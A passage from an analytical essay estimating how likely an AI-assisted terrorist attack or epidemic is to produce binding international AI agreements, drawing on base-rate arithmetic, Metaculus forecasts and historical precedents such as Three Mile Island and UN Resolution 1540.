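| Any binding instrument, worldwide | 4 | 5/17, about 29% |
| The same, counting EU rules | 5 | 6/17, about 35% |

These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The 6% in the top row comes entirely from the starting assumption. With 100 attacks and no successes, the same rule would give about 1%.

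Changing the sample changes the estimate even more. In six of the attacks, the United States was among the targets and something crossed a border: the four lenient successes and the two ransomware cases in the United States. Four successes in six give an estimate of 5/8, or about 63%. The five attacks that stayed within one country include no lenient successes, which gives 1/7, or about 14%. But picking the six after seeing the results will produce a high estimate. Adding 20 less famous attacks that led to nothing binding would lower the strict estimate to 5% and the lenient one to 14%.

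Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent and share an underlying probability, and neither is true here. The response to one attack sometimes shaped the response to a later one. The attacks range from blowing up empty airliners in a desert to killing nearly 3,000 people, and none involved a product that the major powers were racing to improve.

*Warning shots*, another essay from the AI safety community, argues that historical comparisons are always a bad guide because a single AI incident could kill everyone, and people who understood this would react more strongly than they did to past disasters. But a chatbot-assisted terrorist attack would mostly teach people about terrorists and might not persuade them that AI itself could escape control.

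Allowing for these differences, reasonable guesses for the chance of any new binding worldwide instrument within five years might be 10% after the domestic attack, 15% after the cyberattack, 20% after the attack with a Chinese model and 50% after the epidemic. The last figure draws on the history of the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on handling outbreaks. States revised them within five years of both SARS and COVID-19, but not after the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

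Many such instruments would deal only with outbreaks, hackers or terrorists. In each case, the chance of one that restricted AI models, or the supplies an attacker needs, is perhaps a third of the chance of any such instrument. The chance of a verified limit on what states may build seems to be about 1% or 2%, or perhaps 5% after the epidemic. Someone who gave more weight to the four successes could reasonably double most of these numbers.

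### What forecasters have said

There seems to be no published forecast or expert survey on whether an AI-assisted terrorist attack would lead to a treaty. The closest is a two-day workshop in spring 2023, run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, with five or six answering each question on average.

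Participants' median forecast was a 10% chance that the United States would restrict the compute allowed in training runs by 2025, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. That category was broad, since a disaster counted if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of the Security Council's five permanent members to express concern in public. The United States could also impose such a restriction alone. Participants gave a 16% chance that, by 2030, a treaty would have the United States and China open their large training runs to each other. That forecast was not conditional on a disaster.

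A later question, Metaculus' *US-China AI treaty* (2024), asked whether both countries would join any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025, forecasters gave 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. These figures already include the forecasters' guesses about future disasters, so they don't show how much an attack would change the odds. Forecasters could have reached 19% by thinking that an attack had a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of a treaty from 17% to 37%, or by thinking that an attack would make no difference. Another Metaculus question did ask about such a treaty conditionally, but the condition was an American ban or forced sale of TikTok, and only 11 people answered.

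Surveys of experts have covered other parts of the problem. Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* describes a UN survey of 27 experts, in which 44% thought AI-based terrorism very likely and the rest somewhat likely. The survey report appears to date from 2021, and the published results do not cover how governments would respond. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with the worried group putting the probability at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

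Written scenarios are more hopeful than the forecasts. In one story from the 2023 workshop, a terrorist cell uses an AI model to blackmail politicians in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Japan. The outcry leads to a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first but agrees because its access to chips depends on joining. The treaty is plausible in the story because the attack hurts politicians in several capitals and China is at least five years behind. By late 2025, researchers put the gap at months, so an offer of chips would now be a much weaker incentive.

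*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes a scenario in which the United States and China limit training runs after a disaster. In it, governments have to shut down and delete every copy of a dangerous AI system, and both countries then fear AI itself. After a terrorist attack, by contrast, each could still believe that its own models were safe under its own control.

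### Does a crackdown use up the will for a treaty?

Some people would fear that quick domestic laws would take the place of an international agreement. Voters would see that the government had acted, and the opportunity for a treaty would pass. After the Three Mile Island accident, the United States tightened its own nuclear regulation, and no treaty followed. A government that could also regulate foreign companies under its own laws would have less reason to seek a treaty.

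A crackdown at home may even be effective against terrorists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI. They rate the risk of misuse as low both under an international halt to development, which they favour, and under a US government project that takes over AI development and tries to dominate it. They think the US project would bring a high risk of war and of losing control over AI. The ratings are their own judgements, but they show why a government worried only about terrorists could reasonably choose central control at home over a treaty.

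But domestic rules can also become the basis for a later international agreement. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a body that inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, that body became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators, though membership was voluntary. Companies that must follow costly rules at home also want their foreign competitors to follow them. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and American firms complained for years that rivals could still do so. In 1997, 20 years after the ban, the rich countries of the OECD agreed on a binding convention that required its members to pass similar laws.

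The evidence doesn't suggest that passing a domestic law uses up the political will for an international agreement. In the autumn of 2001, the United States secured UN Security Council Resolution 1373 and passed the PATRIOT Act within a month. The content of the domestic law probably matters more. Detention powers and police access to chat records contain nothing that diplomats could copy into a treaty. A DNA screening law with technical tests could become a treaty annex, and suppliers who had paid for screening would have a reason to support it. Rules that apply in other countries, such as the November 2026 rule on renting chips, are more likely to provoke retaliation.

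Diplomats could also prepare a text before any attack. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would probably not be binding, and the Trump administration would probably resist it. But after an attack in 2028, it would be easier to turn a text that most states had already discussed into obligations than to start a new one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues similarly that the public must already understand what a disaster would mean before one can move them to act.

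### Is a duty to legislate a gain or a substitute?

After an attack, states would most easily accept a binding duty to punish people who seek AI help for weapons, and perhaps to control some supplies. Supporters can point out that it would close gaps in national law like the one Khan's network used. The duty would also give governments a committee, a reporting system and officials who knew one another, which they could use to develop stricter rules later. The ozone agreements grew this way, from a framework convention to binding limits.

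Critics would reply that governments use weak rules to avoid strong ones. In more than 22 years, Resolution 1540 has not led to a limit on the nuclear powers' own weapons, and no treaty has replaced it. The comparison with the ozone treaty is also too optimistic, because the leading CFC manufacturer had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no similar product that would let them profit from a ban on large training runs.

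A duty to legislate could replace a capability limit only if states would otherwise have accepted one, and there is little sign that they would. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, and five opposed them, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). If so many governments cannot persuade those two to accept talks on limiting weapons, blocking a duty to legislate against terrorists would not make a limit on AI models more likely. In most of the imagined attacks, the duty would therefore be a small gain.

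The epidemic is the exception. After 50,000 deaths, governments might briefly consider rules they would normally refuse, such as safety tests before a company publishes model weights. A quick resolution against terrorists could let them say they had dealt with the problem without adopting those rules. People who think superintelligence could end humanity would see this as a serious loss, because they might not get another chance. The loss would be smaller for someone concerned only with terrorism, since much of the protection would come from controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers.

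Drafters could reduce the danger by requiring states to revisit, by a fixed date, the question of publishing model weights. The major powers would give up little by agreeing to such a clause, because it would commit them only to another meeting.
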